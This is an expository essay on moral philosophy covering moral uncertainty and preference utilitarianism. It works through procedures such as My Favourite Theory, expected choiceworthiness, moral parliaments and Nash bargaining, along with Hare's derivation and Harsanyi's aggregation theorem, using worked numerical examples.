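One can't just forbid people to divide rules, because some divisions make things clearer. Okasha gives the example of simplicity in astronomy. Copernicus's theory had simpler mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting the positions of the planets took just as much work. It is more accurate to treat simple mathematics and ease of prediction as two kinds of simplicity, even though scientists must then decide how much weight to give each.

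Ross, by contrast, thought that a single duty could vary in strength. A promise to come to dinner binds more strongly than a promise to drop in at a large afternoon reception, since an empty place at dinner causes the host more trouble. He thought it artificial to explain this difference by dividing the guest's responsibility to the host into a fixed duty to keep promises and a separate duty to prevent inconvenience.

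The best solution is to weight the whole consideration before dividing it. If beneficence has one vote, "relieve pain" and "prolong life" can have half a vote each, and the island vote stays tied. If the hospital's benefit scores 8, the survivor might assign 5 to relieving pain and 3 to prolonging life, but he should not count the 8 twice. Dividing a rule can still change the result, with good reason, if its parts favour different options, as when a treatment prolongs a patient's life but increases her pain.

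This solution requires a prior view about which rules belong together and how much each group matters, and the survivor cannot get that view from the vote. If he divides beneficence in two only after noticing that the vote is tied, he is breaking the tie himself in favor of the hospital.

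## Dividing influence among rival moral theories

A survivor who assigns votes to fidelity and beneficence believes that both rules count. Another survivor may believe that only one moral theory is true without knowing which, for instance whether Ross is right that a promise binds in itself or Smart is right that only results matter. He is morally uncertain, which is different from being a pluralist. A pluralist who gives the gold to the hospital still thinks the promise was a real reason against doing so. The uncertain man thinks that if Smart is right, the promise never counted apart from its effects. One person can be both, for instance if he accepts Ross's list of duties but doubts his own view of how much promises weigh.

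*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses three terms to describe the problem facing a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Her credence in a theory is the probability she gives that it is true. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would not prefer any other.

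An option can be appropriate even if the person choosing it is certain that it is wrong. In one case, Susan thinks there is a 50% chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and permissible if it does. A third is slightly wrong either way, and it seems the sensible choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a similar case from Frank Jackson, in which a doctor is uncertain about facts. She has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will partly cure it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. She should prescribe the partial cure, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

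Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that moral uncertainty is like factual uncertainty. They hold that ignorance of the facts may change what a person ought to do but ignorance of morality does not, so she ought to do what the true moral theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people handle uncertainty in the same way whether it concerns biology or something else, and whether the truth is necessary or contingent, so making an exception for moral claims would be arbitrary. Anyone who thinks morality is special must therefore justify the exception, though the reply doesn't show that nobody could.

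### Three theories and one hoard of gold

Suppose the dead man left a daughter, who is poor in this version, and the survivor must give all the gold to one recipient. He divides his credence among three theories: a loyalty theory, on which he should respect the dead man's wishes; a fairness theory, on which he should give the gold to whoever has the best claim to it; and utilitarianism. The invented scores below show how choiceworthy each option is according to each theory.

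| Theory | Credence | Club | Daughter | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 40% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Fairness | 35% | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Utilitarianism | 25% | 0 | 20 | 100 |

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest procedure, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory in which one has the most credence. The survivor's favourite is loyalty, so he sends the gold to the club.

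This rule needs some repair before it works in every case. John is evenly split between a pro-choice view of abortion and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he may sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The rule also says nothing against an option that the favourite theory permits and another theory forbids, even when a different option is permissible on both. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman dealt with these problems in 2014. As MacAskill and colleagues state their version, an option A is appropriate if and only if it meets two conditions:

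1. A theory permits A, no other theory is more credible, and the person has not violated that theory more recently than any theory tied with it.
2. No theory requires some option B and not A, unless a theory at least as credible requires A and not B.

The first condition requires John to follow the same view on Thursday as he did on Wednesday. The second allows less credible theories to be used to choose among options when the most credible theory permits several.

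A more serious problem is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the survivor notices that there are two loyalty theories, one of which also honours wishes the dead man never expressed. He gives each a credence of 20%. Both assign the club, the daughter and the hospital the same scores as before, so nothing relevant to the gold has changed. But fairness, at 35%, is now his favourite theory, and the daughter gets the gold.

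Gustafsson and Torpman would count two theories as one only if the person is certain that she will never face a situation in which they differ. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but MacAskill and colleagues object that it leaves people with a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Tracy, for example, is 98% sure of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much extra weight, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions. Her remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory. She then has to follow it, even when what it recommends is wrong under all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

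Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories whose scores a person can compare and following the group with the most credence. That would help Tracy if the versions of prioritarianism are comparable with each other, but not otherwise.

Another solution is My Favourite Option, which selects the option most likely to be permissible. Tracy would choose whatever the 98 versions recommend. The survivor would send the gold to the club, which has a 40% chance of being right however he divides loyalty. But like My Favourite Theory, this procedure ignores how serious the wrong would be if an option were impermissible.

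*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates this with a dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% in a strict rule against eating pork. The pie is the best choice under the theory she finds most credible. The clams are the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The curry has only a 30% chance of being permissible, but it is the only dish that isn't seriously wrong under any of her theories. If the only drawback is a slightly less enjoyable dinner, the curry seems the better choice.

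### Ranking the options

A credence-weighted majority vote compares the options in pairs. One option beats another if the theories that rank it higher have more than half the total credence. The daughter beats the club by 60% to 40%, because fairness and utilitarianism both rank her higher. She beats the hospital by 75% to 25%. The survivor therefore gives her the gold, although only one of his theories ranks her first.

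Majorities among theories can form a cycle, just as majorities among rules can. When they do, one fallback is to choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

William MacAskill has defended a different rule, which always produces a ranking, though it may contain ties. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by a research organization, explains how it works. Under each theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. One multiplies each score by the credence in the theory and adds up the results:

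- Club: 0.40 × 2 − 0.35 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.4
- Daughter: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.7
- Hospital: −0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.3

The daughter wins again. Dividing loyalty into two versions that agree about the gold changes nothing under either rule.

The Borda rule's result depends on how one counts options. Suppose the survivor adds three slightly worse ways of giving the gold to the hospital, such as handing it over after a delay. Utilitarianism ranks all three above giving it to the daughter, which lowers her score. The hospital now wins by 2.7 to 2.2, although he would never choose any of the new options. He could count all the ways of helping the hospital as one option, but he would then need a rule for deciding which options are the same.

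MacAskill proposed the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. The survivor's theories also imply how much better one option is than another, and the rule does not use this information. For this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider voting unsuitable for such theories.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The most popular procedure among philosophers who write about moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. It treats theories as a gambler treats possible outcomes, multiplying each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory and adding up the results:

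EC(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a)

Here *pᵢ* is the credence in theory *i* and *uᵢ*(a) is that theory's score for option *a*. For the survivor this gives:

- Club: 0.40 × 10 = 4
- Daughter: 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 11.7
- Hospital: 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 100 = 27.1

The hospital wins easily. Utilitarianism supplies 25 of its 27.1 points, although it is the theory the survivor believes least.

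If the scores are comparable, this result is reasonable. A one-in-four chance of a very great wrong can matter more than a larger chance of a small one. The procedure also selects the cautious option for Susan if "slightly wrong" is less than half as bad as "extremely wrong".

But theories, like Ross's duties, have no common scale. If the survivor changes utilitarianism's scores from 0, 20 and 100 to 0, 2 and 10 and keeps the other theories' scores the same, the daughter wins by 7.2 to 4.6. With the original scores, the hospital wins only if a unit of utilitarian choiceworthiness is worth more than 0.23 of a unit on the other two theories, and nothing in the three theories determines whether it is.

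Comparisons look easier between closely related theories. Susan's two theories may give human welfare the same value, which she can use as a common unit to compare how they value chimpanzees. Kira's rule against pork and her welfare theories have no such shared value. MacAskill and colleagues argue that theories can often be meaningfully compared, and they propose putting them on a common scale when they can't.

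### Giving each theory an equal range

One such method, normalization by range, gives each theory's worst option a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. The survivor's table then becomes:

| Theory | Credence | Club | Daughter | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 40% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fairness | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 25% | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expected score | | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

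The daughter is again the best choice. Normalization by variance instead gives the scores the same standard deviation under every theory. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judged it the most promising method of this kind. The daughter is also the best choice under this method, with a score of 1.71, against 1.09 for the hospital and 0.93 for the club.

Under both methods, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the survivor could also give the gold to a rival jockey club that the dead man hated. Loyalty gives this option −90, while fairness and utilitarianism give it 0, the same as the original club. No theory ranks the rival club above the original one. But loyalty's range now runs from −90 to 10, so its scores become 1 for the original club, 0.98 for the daughter and 0.9 for the hospital. The hospital wins by 0.82 to 0.79,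 even though the survivor has learned nothing new about it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The rival club is not on the frontier, so the daughter wins as before.

A remaining objection is that theories may not deserve equal influence over every choice. If the survivor were choosing between two colours of wrapping for the gold, loyalty might give the dead man's favourite colour a trivial advantage. Normalizing over the two colours would stretch that difference to the full range from 0 to 1. A broader version measures the spread of each theory's scores over all possible options, so that a theory has more influence on choices where its scores differ more than usual. This seems better, but someone has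 to decide which options to include.

### Small credences in theories with high stakes

Without normalization, a theory can dominate a decision even if the person hardly believes it. Suppose the survivor lowers his credence in utilitarianism and keeps the ratio between his credences in the other two theories the same. On the original scores, the hospital wins as long as his credence in utilitarianism is above about 7%. If utilitarianism scored the hospital at a million instead of 100, a credence of about 1 in 163,000 would be enough.

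Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with very little credence in this theory might still have to arrange her whole life around it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects have no feelings but spends nearly all her time and money on relieving their suffering, because there are so many of them. Her doubt is partly about a fact, and using expected value leads to the same difficulty when people are uncertain only about facts, since a tiny probability of an astronomically good outcome can outweigh everything else. This problem, known as fanaticism, is therefore not specific to applying expected value to morality, though that won't reassure anyone who finds Heiyau's behaviour absurd.

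Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is objectionable at all. A person who is nearly certain that only consequences matter may still refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because there is some chance that killing is seriously wrong in itself. They find her refusal arguably appropriate. It is hard to accept her reasoning but reject Heiyau's without drawing a line between small and very small credences.

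Normalizing by range limits each theory's influence. With scores between 0 and 1, a theory can add at most its own credence to an option's total. The survivor would then need about 43% credence in utilitarianism for the hospital to win. But avoiding fanaticism creates other problems. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless, is timid, or gives preferences that run in a circle. A timid rule rejects even an enormous increase in a possible gain if the chance of getting it falls slightly.

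Expected choiceworthiness has a related problem with theories on which most options are incomparable. On one way of applying the procedure, even a tiny credence in such a theory would make every option incomparable with every other.

### A parliament of theories

In 2009 Nick Bostrom sketched a political alternative that he had developed with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in the theory. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls the model under-specified. The sketch leaves out how the delegates vote and who decides what they vote on.

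Newberry and Ord fill in some of these details with a procedure they call proportional chances voting:

1. The delegates may trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options and agree on compromises.
2. Each delegate casts one vote, believing that a lottery will give each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.
3. The option with the most votes actually wins.

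The imagined lottery gives even a small party's option some chance of winning, so a majority can't ignore everyone else and the delegates have a reason to look for compromises. A real lottery might select an option that hardly anyone supported, so Newberry and Ord instead choose the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed to believe that the lottery is real.

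In Kira's parliament of 100, the delegates of three theories would bargain against the pork pie, and the ten who care about all animals would bargain against the clams. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry.

The survivor's parliament is harder to predict. Without a deal, the club gets 40 votes, the daughter 35 and the hospital 25, so the club wins, as under My Favourite Theory. The loyalty delegates might agree to support the daughter if ten utilitarians do the same, which would give her 85 votes and the win. In the imagined lottery, loyalty loses 40% × 2 = 0.8 points by switching its own votes and gains 10% × 8 = 0.8 from the utilitarians' switch. Utilitarianism gains 40% × 20 = 8 points from loyalty's switch and loses 10% × 80 = 8 from its own. Both break even, and only the fairness delegates benefit.

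A small change in the scores makes the deal much easier. If the daughter scored 9 points under loyalty instead of 8, an agreement in which nine utilitarians changed their votes would leave both parties better off. The fairness delegates could also offer the others votes on a different question in return, if the parliament had one to consider. The verdict about the gold may therefore depend on what else is on the agenda.

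Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament's agenda is a problem. If the parliament decides one question at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. If it considers a whole lifetime of choices at once, the delegates can make every useful trade, but nobody could work out the result. They recommend using the parliament for the clear, important decisions that philosophers usually discuss, which is more practical advice than a solution.

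The parliament has the advantage that it doesn't require comparing scores between theories, and a theory doesn't get more delegates because more is at stake on it. Newberry and Ord also think it is better at finding compromises than expected choiceworthiness. Suppose two theories, each with half the credence, rate three options at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.55, 0.55). An even lottery between the first two has an expected score of 0.5 on each theory, so delegates would accept the third as a compromise. Expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise only if a point is worth about the same on both theories. If a point on the second theory is worth twice as much, it selects the second option.

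They also claim that some versions of the parliament could select a compromise such as (0.4, 0.4), which expected choiceworthiness can never favour. Their own voting method seems unlikely to select such a compromise, because delegates who expect 0.5 from the lottery have no reason to accept 0.4 unless they dislike risk for its own sake.

Newberry and Ord also show that other procedures resemble parliaments with different rules. Under My Favourite Theory, the largest party has all the power. My Favourite Option is like a vote in which delegates approve every option they consider permissible and may not make deals. Expected choiceworthiness is like a vote in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. This comparison is helpful, but it also shows that deciding to use a moral parliament settles very little until someone chooses its rules.

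### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise by replacing the vote with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has a disagreement score *dᵢ*, which represents what it would get if no agreement were reached. The solution is the option with the largest value of

N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

An option is eligible only if it gives every theory at least its disagreement score. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option scores zero if any theory gains nothing from it.

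In the survivor's case, one can set each theory's disagreement score at its worst available result, which is 0. The club then scores 0 because its gain is 0 under both fairness and utilitarianism, and the hospital scores 0 because its gain is 0 under loyalty. The daughter wins with a score of 8^0.40 × 10^0.35 × 20^0.25 ≈ 10.9.

The full formula also allows lotteries between options. The best choice is then a lottery that gives the daughter about an 85% chance of getting the gold and the hospital a 15% chance. Giving the hospital a small chance is only slightly worse in terms of loyalty and fairness, but much better by utilitarian standards.

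If the survivor multiplies all of utilitarianism's scores by ten, every option's value of *N* grows by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. This counts against Rethink Priorities' suggestion that the problem of comparing theories arises here too because the rule multiplies gains. Dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result either, since the powers add up.

The weak point is the disagreement scores, because imaginary theories have no real fallback and philosophers have to choose one. If the fallback were a lottery in which each theory's favourite option won with a probability equal to its credence, the expected scores would be 6.8 for loyalty, 5 for fairness and 32 for utilitarianism. None of the three recipients would then match the expected score under every theory, because choosing the daughter scores only 20 under utilitarianism. With some fallbacks, the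 method can even select the option favoured by a theory with very low credence, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

The Nash method has some appeal for people who like to divide their donations. In one example, James wants to give money to charity but doesn't know how to compare relieving poverty with helping animals. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, and the worst available result is the fallback, the Nash method divides the money in proportion to his credence in each theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would usually mean giving everything to one cause. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant point out that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this proportional way, but say that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it.

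The Nash method only partly supports splitting the money, because it rates a split no higher than drawing lots, with odds matching the shares, and giving everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations, as James does, would be just as happy with a lottery, and they count this against the method.

Division might suit the survivor even less than it suits James. If the survivor is 60% confident in Ross's theory and 40% in Smart's, sending 60% of the gold to the club would still break his promise. Under Ross's theory, this might be hardly better than sending nothing. A lottery with a 60% chance of keeping the promise in full would then be better than a division by the Nash method.

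Another example shows how much depends on which choices one considers together. Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Each pair of numbers gives the scores under utilitarianism first and the common-sense theory second.

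| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she considers the decisions separately, the Nash method recommends tossing a coin for each. If she considers them together, it recommends letting two die and reducing extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 under both theories. The combined answer is clearly better, but nobody can consider all their decisions together. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, as long as the scores for the two decisions can be added.

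In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a normalized form of expected choiceworthiness, largely because of the problems with lotteries and separate decisions. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### Testing the procedures with a computer model

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, July 2024) introduced a program that applies several of these procedures to charitable giving. Users choose worldviews, set a credence in each, and see how a budget would be divided among some of 19 invented projects.

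Rethink Priorities describes each worldview by its position on which creatures matter, whether people who don't yet exist count, how preventing harm compares with doing good, what makes a life or situation valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. It describes each project by the kinds of benefit it produces, how large the benefits would be if it succeeded, and its chances of success, failure or backfiring. The program combines the two descriptions to score each project under each worldview. Additional money normally does less and less good, so even a single worldview will often support several projects.

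Rethink Priorities tested the tool on a model of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so two-thirds of the delegates represented utilitarian views. The projects covered global health, animal welfare, and global catastrophes such as pandemics.

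| Procedure | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes |
| Moral marketplace | Many causes |
| Nash bargaining | Many causes, with nearly the same result as the marketplace |

In ranked-choice voting, delegates rank the projects, and the project with the fewest first-place votes drops out each round until one has a majority. In approval voting, delegates approve any division of the budget that gives them at least 80% of what their ideal division would. In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends a share of the money equal to its credence.

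The same credences can therefore lead to very different donations, though not all of the differences come from the principles behind the procedures. The delegates use ranked-choice voting to choose a single project, whereas the other procedures divide the whole budget. The resemblance between Nash bargaining and the marketplace is also partly built in, because the tool uses the marketplace as the fallback when bargaining fails. With that fallback, the tool rarely finds a deal that benefits every worldview.

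The results also depended on factual assumptions. The Cassandra Fund, an invented project that raises public awareness of threats to human survival, at first did badly under most procedures. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the size of its possible benefits by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The project's score did not change under a worldview that counts only people who already exist, because the added benefits went to future generations.

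The tool's portrait of non-utilitarian theories is less convincing. Its version of a Kantian gives full weight to humans and none to animals, cares only about justice and equity, and strongly dislikes risk. The tool has no setting for Kant's question of whether everyone could act on the same maxim. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that such theories may be more about what is permissible than about amounts of value, and that its staff found it hard to agree on the settings.

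Rethink Priorities has also built parliaments for narrower questions. In one about which animals to help, shrimp win if the delegates choose a single group by a Borda or ranked-choice vote. The organization calls the examples in this series a proof of concept, because they depend on contentious estimates of which animals are sentient and how much they can suffer or flourish. For a parliament about disputes in bioethics, it invented public health projects with benefits of roughly equal size, so that disagreements about values would stand out. It built another parliament about how to build a social movement, but does not endorse some of its key settings.

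## Preference utilitarianism as a single framework

Someone who is sure of one moral theory can work out what it implies about each question and accept the answer, without delegates or bargaining. Smart approached the island promise this way, but his principle of doing the most good does not specify what counts as good. According to preference utilitarianism, the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, counted equally. R. M. Hare and the economist John Harsanyi each tried to derive a theory of this kind from general premises, without relying on intuitions about particular cases.

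### Preferences instead of pleasure

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), an essay by Brian Tomasik, describes a universe with only two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong as Chris's, a preference utilitarian would stop the towers. A hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, would first ask how much each would enjoy or suffer from the result.

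Preference and hedonistic utilitarianism usually agree, because people mostly want what they expect to enjoy. They disagree about a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or someone who refuses to enter a machine that would give her blissful illusions for life. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi sides with the person who refuses, arguing that we want real success, love and respect, and would not settle for a "fool's paradise" even if we could never tell the difference.

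Harsanyi also objects that happiness theory cannot explain why parents make sacrifices for their children, since it treats every act as a pursuit of one's own happiness. This is a good objection to that theory of motives, but hedonistic utilitarians don't need the theory. They can accept that parents act for their children's sake and claim only that pleasure and pain determine how well anyone's life goes.

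### Hare's derivation

Hare (1976), in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, complained that philosophers tackled practical questions with "a combination of prejudice (called intuition) and rhetoric". He wanted to rely on the logic of moral words instead. In his view, "ought" has two logical features. It is prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something is telling herself to do it. It is also universalizable, so merely reversing two people's roles cannot change whether breaking a promise is wrong (see the profile *Richard Hare*).

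With the more detailed account in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who judges that a person ought to do something prescribes that act for every situation exactly like this one, whichever position she might occupy in it.
2. If she is rational, she considers what each position would be like, including the preferences she would have in it.
3. If she fully knows what she would want in another person's position, she now wants it for that case, as strongly as he does.
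4. She may not add her own present preferences, except as those of one more person affected.
5. So she will prescribe the act that best satisfies all these preferences together, each counted by its strength.

Suppose a drummer has a preference of strength 4 for practising at night, and three neighbours each have a preference of strength 2 for quiet. In the strongest of Mackie's three stages of universalization, the drummer has to imagine disliking the noise as his neighbours do, so he cannot argue that he would enjoy it if he lived next door. He then has preferences for quiet with a total strength of 6, against 4 for practising, so he ought to stop. Hare suggested that the drummer imagine occupying all four positions in random order, an idea Hare took from the philosopher C. I. Lewis.

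### From knowing a preference to sharing it

The third step, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named "conditional reflection", is the most disputed. A pacifist may know that if he had a soldier's temperament, he would want to fight. He may still hope that somebody would stop him in that case. He seems to know the soldier's preference without sharing it.

Hare replied in *Moral Thinking* that thinking of the imagined soldier as "me" already involves taking on the soldier's preferences. If the pacifist doesn't want what the soldier wants, he hasn't really imagined being the soldier. This makes the step true partly by definition. The pacifist could accept Hare's use of "me" and still ask why moral thinking requires him to identify with the soldier so completely.

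Hare thought that people cannot keep a critical distance from the preferences they would have in another person's position. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, is unsure about this and defends a more restricted argument, which places important limits on moral judgements but does not lead to utilitarianism by itself. This seems a fair estimate of what Hare achieved. Someone who ignores how things are for other people is reasoning badly, but it is much harder to show that she must adopt all their preferences at full strength.

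### The fanatic

*Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes the opponent who troubled Hare most, a Nazi so committed to his cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be Jewish. He makes no exception for himself, so universalizability alone doesn't refute him.

In 1976 Hare answered that an ideal is a kind of desire. When the Nazi makes a moral judgement, he must therefore set aside his ideal along with his other desires. He may then count it only as one affected person's desire, with no extra weight for being his own. If his ideal has a strength of 50 and his victim's wish to live has a strength of 100, he has to prescribe that the victim live.

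The answer depends on the disputed third step, since a Nazi who understands his victims' preferences without sharing them has nothing to weigh against his ideal. Even if the answer works, it rules out the fanatic's ideal only when the preferences against it are stronger in total. A million people who each held the ideal with a strength of 1 would outweigh 5,000 victims whose opposing preferences each had a strength of 100.

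Hare thought it illegitimate to argue against utilitarianism with fantastic cases. When critics worried that it might favour extreme inequality, for example, he replied that in actual societies money does less good the more of it a person has, and inequality breeds envy and hatred. Appealing to actual societies is less reassuring about fanatics, because large majorities have often been hostile to small minorities. The victims' preferences would still be far stronger in many real cases, but the minority would be safe only if its preferences outweighed the majority's in total.

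### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 does not require anyone to share another person's preferences. It concerns prospects, which are possible outcomes with their probabilities, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between prospects obey expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of prospects obeys the same theory.
3. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, it is morally at least as good. If someone also finds it better, it is morally better. This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out.

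Expected utility theory has four axioms. Completeness requires that a person can rank any two prospects, possibly as equal. Transitivity requires that her rankings never run in a circle. Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which is better. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else.

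If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, one can measure them with gambles. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least. If she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, the apple has a utility of 0.6 on a scale from coconut (0) to banana (1). The theorem states that the moral value of a prospect is then a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

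W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility and *wᵢ* is a positive weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why utilities are added. Here is a version of the proof with numbers. Ben also likes bananas most and coconuts least, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.3 for him. On the moral scale, two coconuts score 0 and two bananas score 1.

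1. Let *w₁* be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Ben a coconut. If Ben gets a coconut in any case, he doesn't care whether Ann gets an apple or a 60% chance of a banana. Ann doesn't care either, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Ben therefore score 0.6*w₁*.
2. Let *w₂* be the value of giving Ben a banana and Ann a coconut. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Ben and a coconut for Ann score 0.3*w₂*.
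3. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Ben his, while the other person gets a coconut. Each has an even chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good.
4. If *W* is the value of giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, the first toss has a value of 0.5*W*. The other has a value of 0.5(0.6*w₁* + 0.3*w₂*). So *W* = 0.6*w₁* + 0.3*w₂*.

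An egalitarian can object to the comparison of the coin tosses. With one toss, either both people get their fruit or neither does, while the other always leaves exactly one of them with a coconut. If equality matters in itself, the first toss may be better even though nobody has a personal reason to prefer it.

Others reject independence for moral rankings. Suppose Ann and Ben equally need a medicine, but there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, so independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is fairer.

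The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize that it does not extend well to L. J. Savage's decision theory, which derives probabilities from each person's preferences. When people's beliefs differ, their agreement may mean little. Ann and Ben might both welcome a bet because each is sure of winning, and it is hard to see why their agreement should make the bet morally better.

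### What the utilities measure

Amartya Sen objected that even if the theorem is sound, its conclusion is not utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles, and nothing in the proof shows that they measure how well off people are. John Weymark developed this objection.

Suppose well-being has its own units, and a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have 5 units each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the theorem ranks the equal distribution higher, so it would support prioritarianism instead of utilitarianism.

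The gap closes if a prospect is always as good for a person as the average well-being she can expect from it. But then a fair coin toss that would either double her well-being or reduce it to zero would be just as good for her as keeping what she has. Most people would refuse that gamble and think it sensible to do so.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" referred to one precise quantity. Someone who calls one box twice the size of another might mean that its edges are twice as long, but its faces are then four times as large and its volume eight times as large. Greaves thinks that early utilitarians' talk of well-being was just as imprecise, so Harsanyi could make it precise by using utilities from gambles without measuring the wrong thing.

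In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considered another defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He agreed that it identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but rejected the defence on normative grounds.

A preference utilitarian still has to measure how strong preferences are, so she doesn't avoid the dispute by leaving well-being out of her theory. Suppose Ann wants a strawberry exactly half as much as a banana, on a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. She may still refuse to swap the strawberry for less than a 70% chance of a banana, because she hates gambling. The strawberry's utility is then 0.7. Greaves could reply that "half as much" has no clear meaning until we choose a way to measure it. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the utilitarian's sum depends partly on that choice.

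### Comparing persons

The theorem also leaves the weights open. Suppose a third person, Cal, joins Ann and Ben, and they have to choose between two policies.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Total if Ann's scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Y wins by 1.2 to 1. But Ann's numbers would describe her preferences equally well if they were all doubled, since she would still make the same choices between outcomes and between gambles. X would then win by 2 to 1.2. Choosing a policy requires knowing whether a unit on Ann's scale is worth more than 1.2 units on the others' scales, and we can't learn this from their choices. Moral theories without a common scale raise the same problem.

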